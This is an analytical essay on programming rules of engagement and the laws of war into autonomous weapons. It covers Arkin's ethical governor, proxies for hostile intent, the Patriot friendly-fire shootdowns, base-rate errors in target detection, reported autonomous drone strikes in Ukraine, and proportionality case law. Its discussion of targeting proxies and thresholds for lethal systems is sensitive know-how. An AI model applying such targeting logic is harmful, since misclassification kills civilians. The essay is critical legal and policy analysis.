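They demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi, and a mission rule obliged the drone to engage convoys. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It then permitted the drone to release a 500-pound bomb at a point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

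The demonstrations showed that the logic worked when its inputs were correct. They did not test whether a drone could get correct inputs, because each scenario started with a target the drone had already identified. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that accurate discrimination was a major assumption of the research.

The encoding also changed some of the rules. The law protects a cultural site from attack, but the formula forbids firing at anything near one, and someone had to decide what counts as near. The record still lists the laws of war as the origin of this stricter rule. The governor also fires only when a rule obliges it to, whereas ROE mostly permit force and leave the choice to the commander. A programmer would therefore have to enter permission to attack convoys as an obligation.

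The weapon search has a similar problem. As written, it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result, so it minimises harm across release points but not across weapons. The drone in the convoy scenario also carried Hellfire missiles. Under the designers' invented figures, a Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet and has a 20% chance of success against such a convoy, while the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and has a 90% chance of success. A commander with a duty to minimise civilian harm would at least have to consider the missiles, but the search would have ended before reaching them.

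Since then, armies have concentrated on finding targets and coordinating weapons. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine on drones in Ukraine. It concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it entirely on its own, though Russia's V2U comes closest. The same paper later says that Russia is fielding "fully autonomous systems", so it is evidently hard to say where full autonomy begins. Ukraine also uses software called Delta to combine data from many sensors and keep its drones out of each other's way.

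CSIS expects software of this kind to soon select targets without a human operator. It wants the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to cover this software as well as the weapons that the software commands. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. If one program assigns targets to hundreds of drones, a check like the governor's would probably belong in that program, where a single encoding error could affect every drone.

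### Who interprets the rules

A year before the governor's demonstrations, Lin, Bekey and Abney were optimistic about programmed ROE in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research. They expected staff to program the ROE for each mission into a robot. They thought this might be technically difficult but saw "no special ethical concerns" as long as the ROE respected the law of war. In their view, giving a robot unlawful ROE would be wrong, but no more so than giving them to soldiers. Robots might even do better, because a properly programmed robot would refuse an unlawful order that soldiers, trained to obey, might carry out.

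Lin and colleagues are right that an unlawful order is equally wrong whether a soldier or a robot receives it. Their claim about refusal is harder to accept because the robot would first have to recognise that the order was unlawful. Their example is a rule that lets troops attack across the border of a state with which they are not at war, which they say "arguably" violates the law. Lawyers could debate such a case for years, but the robot would need an answer before the mission. They concede in their introduction that programming the law and the ROE might be less simple than it first appears.

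In the interview *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, the philosopher Peter Asaro, who favours banning autonomous lethal weapons, argued that a robot cannot do the interpretive work needed to apply rules to real situations. Engineers instead give it an interpretation they have already made, he said, based on assumptions that may turn out to be false. He also argued that ROE are sometimes vague, confusing or inconsistent, and that people do not always understand how to apply them, so he could not see how robots would do better.

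The objection about interpretation is the stronger of the two, and the governor's cemetery rule is a good example. A military could partly answer it by having the commander who issues the ROE approve every test and threshold. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients settle their future medical treatment. Commanders would study an autonomous system's behaviour in simulations slowed down or sped up to a human pace, then decide before deployment what it may do. The interpretation would then be the commander's own, but it would cover only situations that somebody had thought to simulate.

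The objection about confusion is only partly right. A computer cannot work out what a rule means if its drafters never decided, but it can apply one interpretation consistently, which confused soldiers cannot. Encoding the rules can also expose contradictions before anyone is in danger. A programmer working from the sample exchange on smuggling would have to ask which of its two rules on deadly force the commander meant. However, if the chosen interpretation is bad, the program will apply it every time.

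Asaro likes the idea of using the governor as a safeguard on human decisions, with a warning that the operator must deliberately override. He also accepts that, with enough work, programmers can probably build systems that outperform people at any well-defined task, but he doubts that these systems can handle situations their designers did not foresee.

### Encoding hostile intent beside the apartment block

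Suppose the attacker sends a patrol to check whether the object beside the apartment block is a rocket launcher, and an armed drone covers the patrol. The ROE include the rule "You may engage persons showing hostile intent." Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, which no camera can measure directly, so the programmer has to choose measurable signs, or proxies, to stand in for the words of the rule.

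| Part of the rule | Proxy | Whom it wrongly admits | Whom it wrongly excludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | The heat and outline of an adult | A tall child | A fighter hidden under a blanket |
| Able to attack | Carries a rifle, with 90% confidence | A resident with a household rifle, or with a pipe that looks like one | A bomber with a hidden vest |
| Intends to attack | Moves towards the patrol for two seconds | A father running to fetch his child | A marksman who keeps still |
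| Imminently | Is within 150 metres of the patrol | A neighbour at his own front door | A marksman 250 metres away |
| Shows it | Ignores a loudspeaker warning for five seconds | Someone who is deaf or does not understand the language | A fighter who pretends to obey |

The program permits fire only when a person meets all five tests. This protects many of the people in the third column, since a father without a rifle passes the test for intention but fails the one for ability. A fighter can also escape by failing any one test.

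Asaro writes that in Afghanistan nearly every household kept guns, and people came out armed when they heard shooting. The ROE let commandos kill civilians who presented a threat by carrying guns, and many people with no interest in fighting US forces died. If a shot is fired in the street beside the apartment block, a father who hurries with the family rifle towards his child, and towards the patrol, can meet all five tests, while the marksman fails two.

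Any adjustment the programmer makes to the tests shifts risk between the patrol and the residents. Extending the distance to 300 metres would cover the marksman, but also every armed resident across the street, and the rule would still miss him if he did not move. Requiring a person to aim at the patrol would spare most armed residents, but it might let the marksman shoot first. The sensor data cannot determine how much risk each group should bear.

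The sentence in the ROE leaves other choices open. If the patrol has withdrawn and a man aims at the drone, someone must already have decided whether a threat to a machine alone justifies killing him. The word "may" also allows a soldier with permission to fire to wait. Unless the programmer adds a rule for waiting, the drone will fire at everyone it is permitted to shoot.

Halfway through the mission, ceasefire talks begin, and headquarters forbids firing within 100 metres of the apartment block except in self-defence. The programmer can add the distance quickly, but the exception is much harder because the rule on hostile intent is itself a rule of self-defence. In a design like the governor's, prohibitions override everything else, so if the programmer enters the order as an ordinary prohibition, the drone will hold its fire even while a gunman by the entrance shoots at the patrol. If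 the programmer includes the exception, the drone will apply the same five tests as before, and the order will do nothing to protect the father with the rifle, whose death could end the talks.

A sergeant who knew about the talks would probably accept more risk before firing, without being given a new threshold. For the drone to act similarly, someone would have to decide how much more risk to accept, perhaps by requiring 98% confidence instead of 90%. Staff would then have to test the change and send it to the drone, and a drone out of radio contact would keep following the old rule.

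A real change of this kind followed the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark. According to the official account quoted by Trsek, the revised ROE clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and emphasised that they "do not have to be shot at before responding". Human captains could adjust to the change of emphasis, but a programmer would have had to decide which thresholds to lower and by how much.

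### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is more likely. Hawley recalls that early studies found its algorithms too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's guidance at first advised against automatic mode. That advice changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and the Army came to trust it.

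Early on 23 March 2003 local time, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were "very broad" because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent towards its base matched them. The system considered features such as speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The inquiry board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

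IFF should have prevented the mistake, but it failed in both the Tornado and the battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

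*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and ROE. The British board judged that the ROE were "not robust enough" to prevent the system from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew from then firing in self-defence. In practice, the meaning of the rule the crew followed depended on the criteria in the software.

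Commanders then ordered the launchers to standby so they could check again before any shot, but some batteries remained in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. In automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and Hawley believes its seeker then picked up a nearby US Navy F-18. The pilot died. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from another Washington think tank, treats this explanation as possible but unproven.

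The criteria failed in the Tornado case because they were too broad. In the F-18 case, an order that made sense to a person had a different effect because of a setting the officer did not know about or had forgotten.

Patriot did well at the main task the Army had sent it to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. The two shootdowns amount to only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, a test can be dangerous even if it would be adequate against mostly hostile traffic.

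Encoded errors can also repeat, because, CNAS argues, every copy of an automated system may fail in the same way under the same conditions, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. CNAS credits human operators with regaining control before the failures could multiply, although human error had contributed to both shootdowns.

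After the loss of the F-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, changed the ROE. Crews now needed its specific authorisation to fire, even in self-defence. The new rule was clear, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the change effectively removed Patriot from combat, though luckily no more missiles came.

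The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, although Hawley found that training had not become much longer. Mistaken identification remains a problem beyond Patriot. *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, in New Lines Magazine, recounts how a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, though both crew members ejected safely.

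## Specifying who and what may be attacked

In 2003, Patriot batteries only had to distinguish aircraft from missiles and friends from enemies, and they still shot down two friendly aircraft. On the ground, the principle of distinction requires an attacker to classify every person and object it might target. Some categories are far easier to specify than others, and the table lists five, roughly from easiest to hardest.

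| Category | Facts that settle its status | What a sensor can observe | What the law requires in case of doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object military by nature, such as a warship | Its type, and whether destroying it would still bring a military advantage | Shape, heat, sound, radar signature, course | Feasible checks, but no presumption that it is civilian |
| Object military by use, such as a house holding weapons | What is inside, who uses it, and whether the use continues | The outside of the building, and the people and loads that come and go | Presume that it is civilian |
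| Uniformed fighter | Membership of the enemy's armed forces, other than as a medic or chaplain | Clothing, markings, weapons | Presume that the person is a civilian |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | What the act is, what harm it does, which side it supports, and when it ends | Movements and objects carried | Presume that the person is a civilian (the treaty has no separate presumption about participation) |
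| Fighter who is surrendering or wounded | A clear sign of surrender, or incapacity, with no hostile act or attempt to escape | Posture, gestures, a dropped weapon, stillness | Spare anyone the attacker should recognise as surrendering or incapacitated |

The ICRC thinks the amount of doubt needed to trigger these presumptions depends on the situation, and that the attacker must decide in each case whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack". If the ICRC is right, a programmer who sets one confidence level for every target departs from the law.

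### Warships, trucks and houses

Objects that are military by nature include weapons, military radars, tanks and warships. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against such objects, and mostly in places without civilians. This makes sense because such an object's appearance indicates its legal status. A profile based on the sound, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, and the submarine will probably still be a military objective when the weapon finds it.

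Target recognition has practical limits. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones in Ukraine recognise targets at about 1 km on average in combat, and at up to 2 km in the best conditions. The software needs constant updates from the battlefield because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. Even a perfect match doesn't fully settle whether a target may lawfully be attacked. A burned-out tank still has the right shape, but destroying it would bring no military advantage, so it fails half of the test in Article 52.

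A house holding weapons looks like any other house. A programmer could choose a proxy, such as men carrying long crates through the door in the past 12 hours, but a furniture delivery could match it too. The system would also need to detect when fighters move the weapons out, because the house then normally becomes civilian again, and a drone watching the front door would miss them leaving by the back. It is harder still to tell when an object is military by purpose, because that depends on what the enemy intends to do with it.

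The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon with a target profile for such trucks might well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature. Under such a treaty, a commander could still choose to bomb the house, but would have to judge what was inside and keep that judgement up to date.

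### Uniformed fighters

The law permits attacks on enemy soldiers because of their status, so even a sleeping soldier is a lawful target. Kevin Jon Heller concludes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that finding soldiers in uniform is a matter of recognising objects and requires no insight into anyone's mind. He was replying to critics who object that autonomous weapons are not human, and he notes that these critics generally accept that uniforms make the task easier.

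Heller's evidence that machines can do this is weaker. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with almost 95% accuracy. That result is a poor guide to how well a drone would recognise a muddy soldier half hidden by trees. Heller also slightly overstates the law when he writes that it permits attacks on anyone wearing the enemy's uniform. Army medics and chaplains wear uniforms too, and the law protects them, so a profile would need a way to exclude them.

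Uniforms are no help at all around the rocket launcher if the 20 fighters in the district dress like their neighbours.

### Direct participation in hostilities

Guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 breaks direct participation in hostilities down into three tests:

- Threshold of harm. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects.
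- Direct causation. The act, or the military operation it belongs to, must cause that harm in one causal step.
- Belligerent nexus. The act must have the purpose of supporting one side to the detriment of the other.

Someone who fires at troops, marks targets or carries ammunition to soldiers on the front line meets all three tests, but someone who sells the soldiers bread does not. Lawyers disagree about people further removed from the attack, such as a person who assembles a roadside bomb for others to plant.

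For a programmer, the main dispute is whether applying these tests requires understanding other people. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because, it argued, they would lack human qualities that help protect civilians, such as the ability to work out people's intentions by understanding their emotions. Asaro makes a broader argument. He notes that the ICRC called its tests guidelines, not rules, and thinks applying them takes a sophisticated understanding of tactics, cause and effect, and the society in which the act takes place. Without that understanding, an attacker could mistake personal self-defence, or an official's ordinary work, for participation in the war.

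Heller replies that the tests are about acts. The ICRC's guidance defines belligerent nexus by the objective purpose of the act, not by hostile intent or other states of mind. A civilian who shoots at soldiers is therefore a lawful target whether he does it out of conviction or for money.

Heller is right about what the guidance says, and that probably settles the matter for shooting. But sensors can't detect every objective fact. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he steals for personal gain and loses it if he steals to help the enemy, but a camera would record the same theft in both cases. Similarly, a woman with a phone on the roof of the apartment block may be reporting the patrol's position or talking to her sister. An attacker would need to know what she was saying, or to whom. Better intelligence could provide that without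 any insight into her emotions, so the critics are only partly right about what is missing.

*Losing Humanity* also gives the example of a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch argued that a human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two others with guns. Heller answers that the first question is whether the guns are real, and he cites a detector that recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. If the toys are too realistic for that, the mother's words may reveal that it is a game, and a machine could understand a foreign language better than most soldiers. But he concedes that if she shouts nothing clear, a person would be better at understanding why she is afraid and at recognising play. Software that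 interprets video and speech has improved a great deal since he wrote this in 2023, so the gap is probably narrower now.

### Surrender and wounds

A soldier who matches a target profile can gain protection within seconds by surrendering or collapsing. Some critics argue that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, which only people can do. Heller disagrees, because Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, whatever he privately intends. Heller quotes a 1987 ICRC commentary that lists the usual signs of surrender. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, or stop firing, wave a white flag and come out of shelter. An aircrew waggles the wings, with the cockpit open if possible, and a ship stops firing and lowers its flag. Heller thinks a machine needs to recognise only this limited set of behaviours.

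The list is less settled than he suggests. The commentary introduces the first sign with the words "in general", so the list reads more like a set of examples than a complete code. The ICRC now says there is no single agreed method of surrendering. Belgium and France, for instance, interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC also warns that a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look similar to a sensor.

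More time would help to tell those two soldiers apart. Heller argues that a machine could wait longer than a frightened soldier before firing because it has no instinct for self-preservation. This is an advantage, at least when the machine is not protecting a patrol that the man might shoot. Heller accepts that a machine would struggle to detect a fake surrender, but points out that fighters would have given up the trick long ago if it did not work on people.

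Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise because they don't have to signal anything to be protected. An unconscious man and a sniper both lie still and give off body heat. A man in severe pain may wave his arms incoherently or crawl towards the enemy's lines to get help. Heller's point that the law looks at outward acts is little help here, since the protection depends on the man's physical condition.

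The ICRC adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may be unlawful. These weapons would probably strike soldiers who were already out of the fight, which could breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people.

### Twenty fighters among a thousand adults

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly wrong answers when fighters are rare. If a detector scans the 1,000 adults around the launcher, catching 95% of the 20 fighters and wrongly flagging 5% of the 980 civilians, it flags 19 fighters and 49 civilians. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

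(0.95 × 20) ÷ (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 980) = 19 ÷ 68, or about 28%

Reducing the false flags makes a large difference:

| Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 1% | 19 | About 10 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 19 | About 1 | 95% |

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, meaning how common fighters are in the district, as well as on the detector. If 500 of the 1,000 adults were fighters, the original detector would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, and 95% of its flags would be correct. If only 10 of the adults around the launcher were fighters, that share would fall to about 16%. A manufacturer could truthfully describe the detector as 95% accurate in all these cases, so the commander also needs an estimate of the base rate to judge how likely a flag is to be correct.

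A flagged person has a 28% chance of being a fighter and so is more likely to be a civilian, which must count as doubt on any reading of the law. The output would be disastrous as a list of people to attack, but it could still be useful as a list of people to look at more closely, since it narrows 1,000 adults down to 68 and misses only one fighter.

Running the detector again on the 68 people could make the flags much more accurate. If its errors were random, about 18 fighters and two or three civilians would still be flagged, so about 88% of the remaining flags would be right. But errors are often not random, and a plumber whose pipe looks like a rifle will probably look armed the second time too. Repeated scans can also make things worse if staff keep a list of everyone who has ever been flagged. With random errors and one scan a day, the detector would wrongly flag about 390 of the 980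 civilians at least once in ten days.

The calculation is valid only if "fighter" is a fixed label and somebody knows the detector's true error rates in this district. But a civilian may take part in the fighting for an hour and then go home, and one of the 19 fighters may be lying wounded. The calculation also doesn't establish whether an attacker who is 66% sure, or even 95% sure, is sure enough to attack.

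The same arithmetic applies when people choose targets. Heller recounts a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which a commander learns that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof. He sends a drone to destroy a Jeep that matches and kills civilians, because he never asked how many cars in the area fit the description, and most cars there did. A similar mistake contributed to a real American attack in 2015 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which killed dozens of civilians. The building had the same type of arch as a nearby Taliban base, and the attackers took this as confirmation that they had the right target, although such arches are common in the region.

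### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that it then selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

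Several pieces of evidence support this. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish newspaper report, points out that a missing antenna would not prove much by itself, since a drone could follow a preset route. The stronger evidence came from a small Nvidia computer on board, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing what types of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

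Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers photographed inside them were its own. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The claim about that drone's code therefore rests on investigators from Ukraine, a party to the war. Kramer quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS as saying this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

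If the investigators are right, the main failure was probably in the choice of target rather than in recognition. The drone may have been able to identify propane tanks correctly, but a propane tank at a city petrol station is normally a civilian object. It could become a military objective if, for example, the station were supplying an army, but the reported findings mention nothing that would have let the drone check. The people who chose the station and trained the drone to attack such tanks had already got the law wrong or ignored it. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at tanks and pumps at petrol stations in these trials, as well as at military recruitment centres.

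*AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a report on the Slovenian news site 24ur, describes how residents hang plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide the tanks' shape from the drones' cameras.

### The test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says his company dealt with the difficulty of recognising fighters by choosing an area and attacking everything in it. In June 2026, New Scientist published his account of a 2024 test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then switched to what the company called Terminator mode. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

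The evidence is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. Piloted drones later found a few dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck in the area, but there is no recording of the attack, and soldiers on that front could have died in other ways. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) stresses that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in what his drones can do. The government would have reason to stay silent, because its defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. An officer who had no part in the test told New Scientist that his own unit always keeps an operator in control.

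The method is appealing because of the base rate. In a strip of front line where almost everyone is an enemy soldier, even a crude detector of human beings would be right almost every time. But before the launch, somebody still has to establish that civilians have left and that no friendly troops are nearby. УНІАН's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica, mentions the risk of hitting either group.

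Limiting attacks to a chosen area also does not protect soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Artillery has the same defect, since a shell cannot respond to a surrender. But a shell lands where the gunner aimed it, while a drone in Terminator mode would seek out each person it detected, including a wounded man who had crawled away from the others.

### How well soldiers do

Heller thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his fear. He changes the story of the toy guns so that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend die. Noisy fighting surrounds him, and the boys are fifteen. Heller argues that this soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire by reflex. In his view, the machine only has to do better than soldiers like this one. He adds that artillery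 and bomber crews never see the people they kill, so their human understanding cannot help those people.

He supports the argument with a large body of research on human error:

- In one experiment, very anxious police officers gave almost twice as many wrong responses as calmer ones, and shot at nearly one in five suspects who were surrendering.
- American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.
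- Students who held a gun were more likely to think that other people were holding guns than students who held a ball.
- Among Norwegian cadets who had gone a long time without sleep, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- Patriot operators made more mistakes about aircraft when misleading information arrived early in the track, because they stuck to their first impression.

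Heller also doubts that training can fix this. The US Army has looked at techniques such as asking soldiers to consider the opposite of what they are about to decide, but soldiers in combat may not have time for them, according to a review for the Army.

The research makes it hard to claim that soldiers reliably read people's intentions under fire, but it does not show that machines do better. The experiments tested people, many of them students, cadets or police officers, and did not measure a machine's error rate on the same scenes. Heller's conclusion that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers is therefore a forecast. It is more plausible for recognising a uniform or raised hands than for deciding what a man with a crate is doing.

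Autonomous weapons would also repeat some human errors. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated it blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The military expected an attack from a car of a particular make and model at that location, and the operators discounted signs that they were watching civilians. An autonomous weapon given the same description as its target profile would probably have struck the same car.

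Asaro rejects the comparison with exhausted soldiers for a different reason. He argues that people make allowances for soldiers who err under extreme stress, but that no one should design a weapon to that standard. He also distinguishes whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably from whether it should make them at all. On the second question, Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points and cannot understand the value of a human life.

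Heller answers that the machine decides nothing, and that the decision to kill belongs to the people who determined what kinds of person and object it would attack. This does not fully answer the objection, since those people never consider the particular person who dies. But it puts responsibility for a bad target profile on whoever wrote or approved it, such as the people who trained a drone to look for propane tanks.

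## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

A strike on a correctly identified target can still be unlawful. Suppose the object beside the apartment block is definitely a working rocket launcher, and the staff have chosen the weapon and the hour that endanger the fewest residents. They still expect the strike to kill four civilians. The commander must decide whether four deaths would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage of destroying the launcher.

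Neither the treaty nor the published military manuals supply a calculation for this. In *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel quotes an Israeli manual's statement that there is "no set formula" for weighing civilian damage against military benefit. Gisel, a legal adviser at the ICRC, was reporting on a 2016 meeting in Quebec, where about 20 military, academic and government experts from 16 countries discussed the proportionality rule for two days. They spoke anonymously and for themselves, so their views are not the ICRC's official position.

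### Two sides with no common unit

Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. The staff can estimate a number of deaths, but military advantage has no natural unit. Destroying the launcher might save some soldiers, keep a bridge open or let an advance begin a day earlier. Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, argues that proportionality presupposes a third element that relates civilian losses to military advantage. Money lets shoppers compare apples with oranges, but the treaty names no equivalent for judging an attack.

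Civilian harm also combines different kinds of harm, since the treaty counts deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects together. The experts in Quebec agreed that a civilian life outweighs civilian property, and one suggestion was that any commander would destroy 30 shops to spare ten people. They disagreed about whether property damage could ever be serious enough to outweigh a single life.

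Civilian harm and military advantage can be compared without a common unit. Judges match prison terms to crimes without one, and some attacks are easy to assess. A Canadian manual treats an air strike on an ammunition dump as proportionate even though a farmer is ploughing the next field, while a Belgian text treats bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city as disproportionate. Gisel points out that the examples in manuals are usually this obvious, so they are little help in weighing four deaths against the destruction of a rocket launcher.

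The launcher's value also depends on the attacker's wider plan. If a brigade has to cross a river within the launcher's range tonight, the launcher could wreck the operation. By noon tomorrow, the brigade may be across and out of range. Destroying the launcher would then be worth much less, although the same four people would be at risk and a camera pointed at the launcher would record no difference.

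One scenario at the Quebec meeting concerned a power station that supplies an enemy command post, a city and its hospitals. The organisers asked how the advantage of destroying the station would change if the command post had generators, if the post was directing active fighting, if other posts could take over its work, or if the attack was part of an operation to capture the city. Another question on the agenda was how much advantage an attacker gains by destroying a missile launch site that its missile defences already make almost useless. If the brigade had such defences, the launcher beside the apartment block might be a fairly minor target.

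The experts agreed that destroying the same type of tank can justify different numbers of civilian deaths in different conflicts. One discussed an enemy commander travelling in a taxi with the driver and four other civilians. Killing an important commander might justify those deaths in a conventional war, but in a counter-insurgency the attack might damage the attacker's cause so much that little military advantage remained.

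Finally, "excessive" does not specify a ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. According to one expert at the meeting, the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested the word when states were looking for an alternative to "proportionate", and the conference kept it without much discussion. The drafting records contain no explanation for the choice. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the harm would be "clearly excessive", which is a higher threshold. An acquittal under that statute therefore does not establish that the attack was lawful.

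### The reasonable commander

Because there is no formula, tribunals ask what a reasonable person in the attacker's position would have concluded. The leading statements come from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court. In 2000 a committee reporting to the court's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia proposed the standard of a "reasonable military commander". It accepted that commanders with different doctrines, combat experience and national histories may disagree in close cases, but thought that many of them would still agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate.

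In 2003, the judges who tried Stanislav Galić, the commander of Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties. This test protects a commander who had no way of knowing that 30 people were sheltering in a cellar, but not one who had a report about the cellar and never read it.

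A computer could help a reviewer with this part of the test by logging exactly what information the system had when it recommended the strike. But the judges' test only establishes whose viewpoint and information a reviewer should use. It still contains the word "excessive", and doesn't explain how to compare civilian harm with military advantage. One of Gisel's experts made a similar objection, that reasonableness alone would not be much of a standard. Judges must also act reasonably, the expert argued, but they apply criteria that the law has set.

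Case law has filled few of the gaps. The Galić judges considered artillery fire at an unknown number of unarmed, off-duty soldiers in a crowd of 200 civilians, and held that an attacker would have expected clearly excessive harm. The judges who later tried Radovan Karadžić classified the same incident as a different violation, indiscriminate fire.

In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the court examined the shelling of an apartment belonging to Milan Martić, a Serb leader. The judges accepted that the fire, though very unlikely to hit him, could disrupt his ability to move, communicate and command, but they found the risk to civilians in the area excessive. The appeal judges overturned the judgment. On the shelling of the apartment, they objected that the trial court had not concretely assessed comparative military advantage or made any findings on the resulting damage or casualties.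 Two of the appeal judges dissented.

The trial judges in the case of Jadranko Prlić and others also found an attack, the heavy shelling of eastern Mostar, excessive without first determining its military advantage. In 2017 the appeal judges held that this was a legal error, but they upheld the conviction for unlawful attacks on civilians on other grounds.

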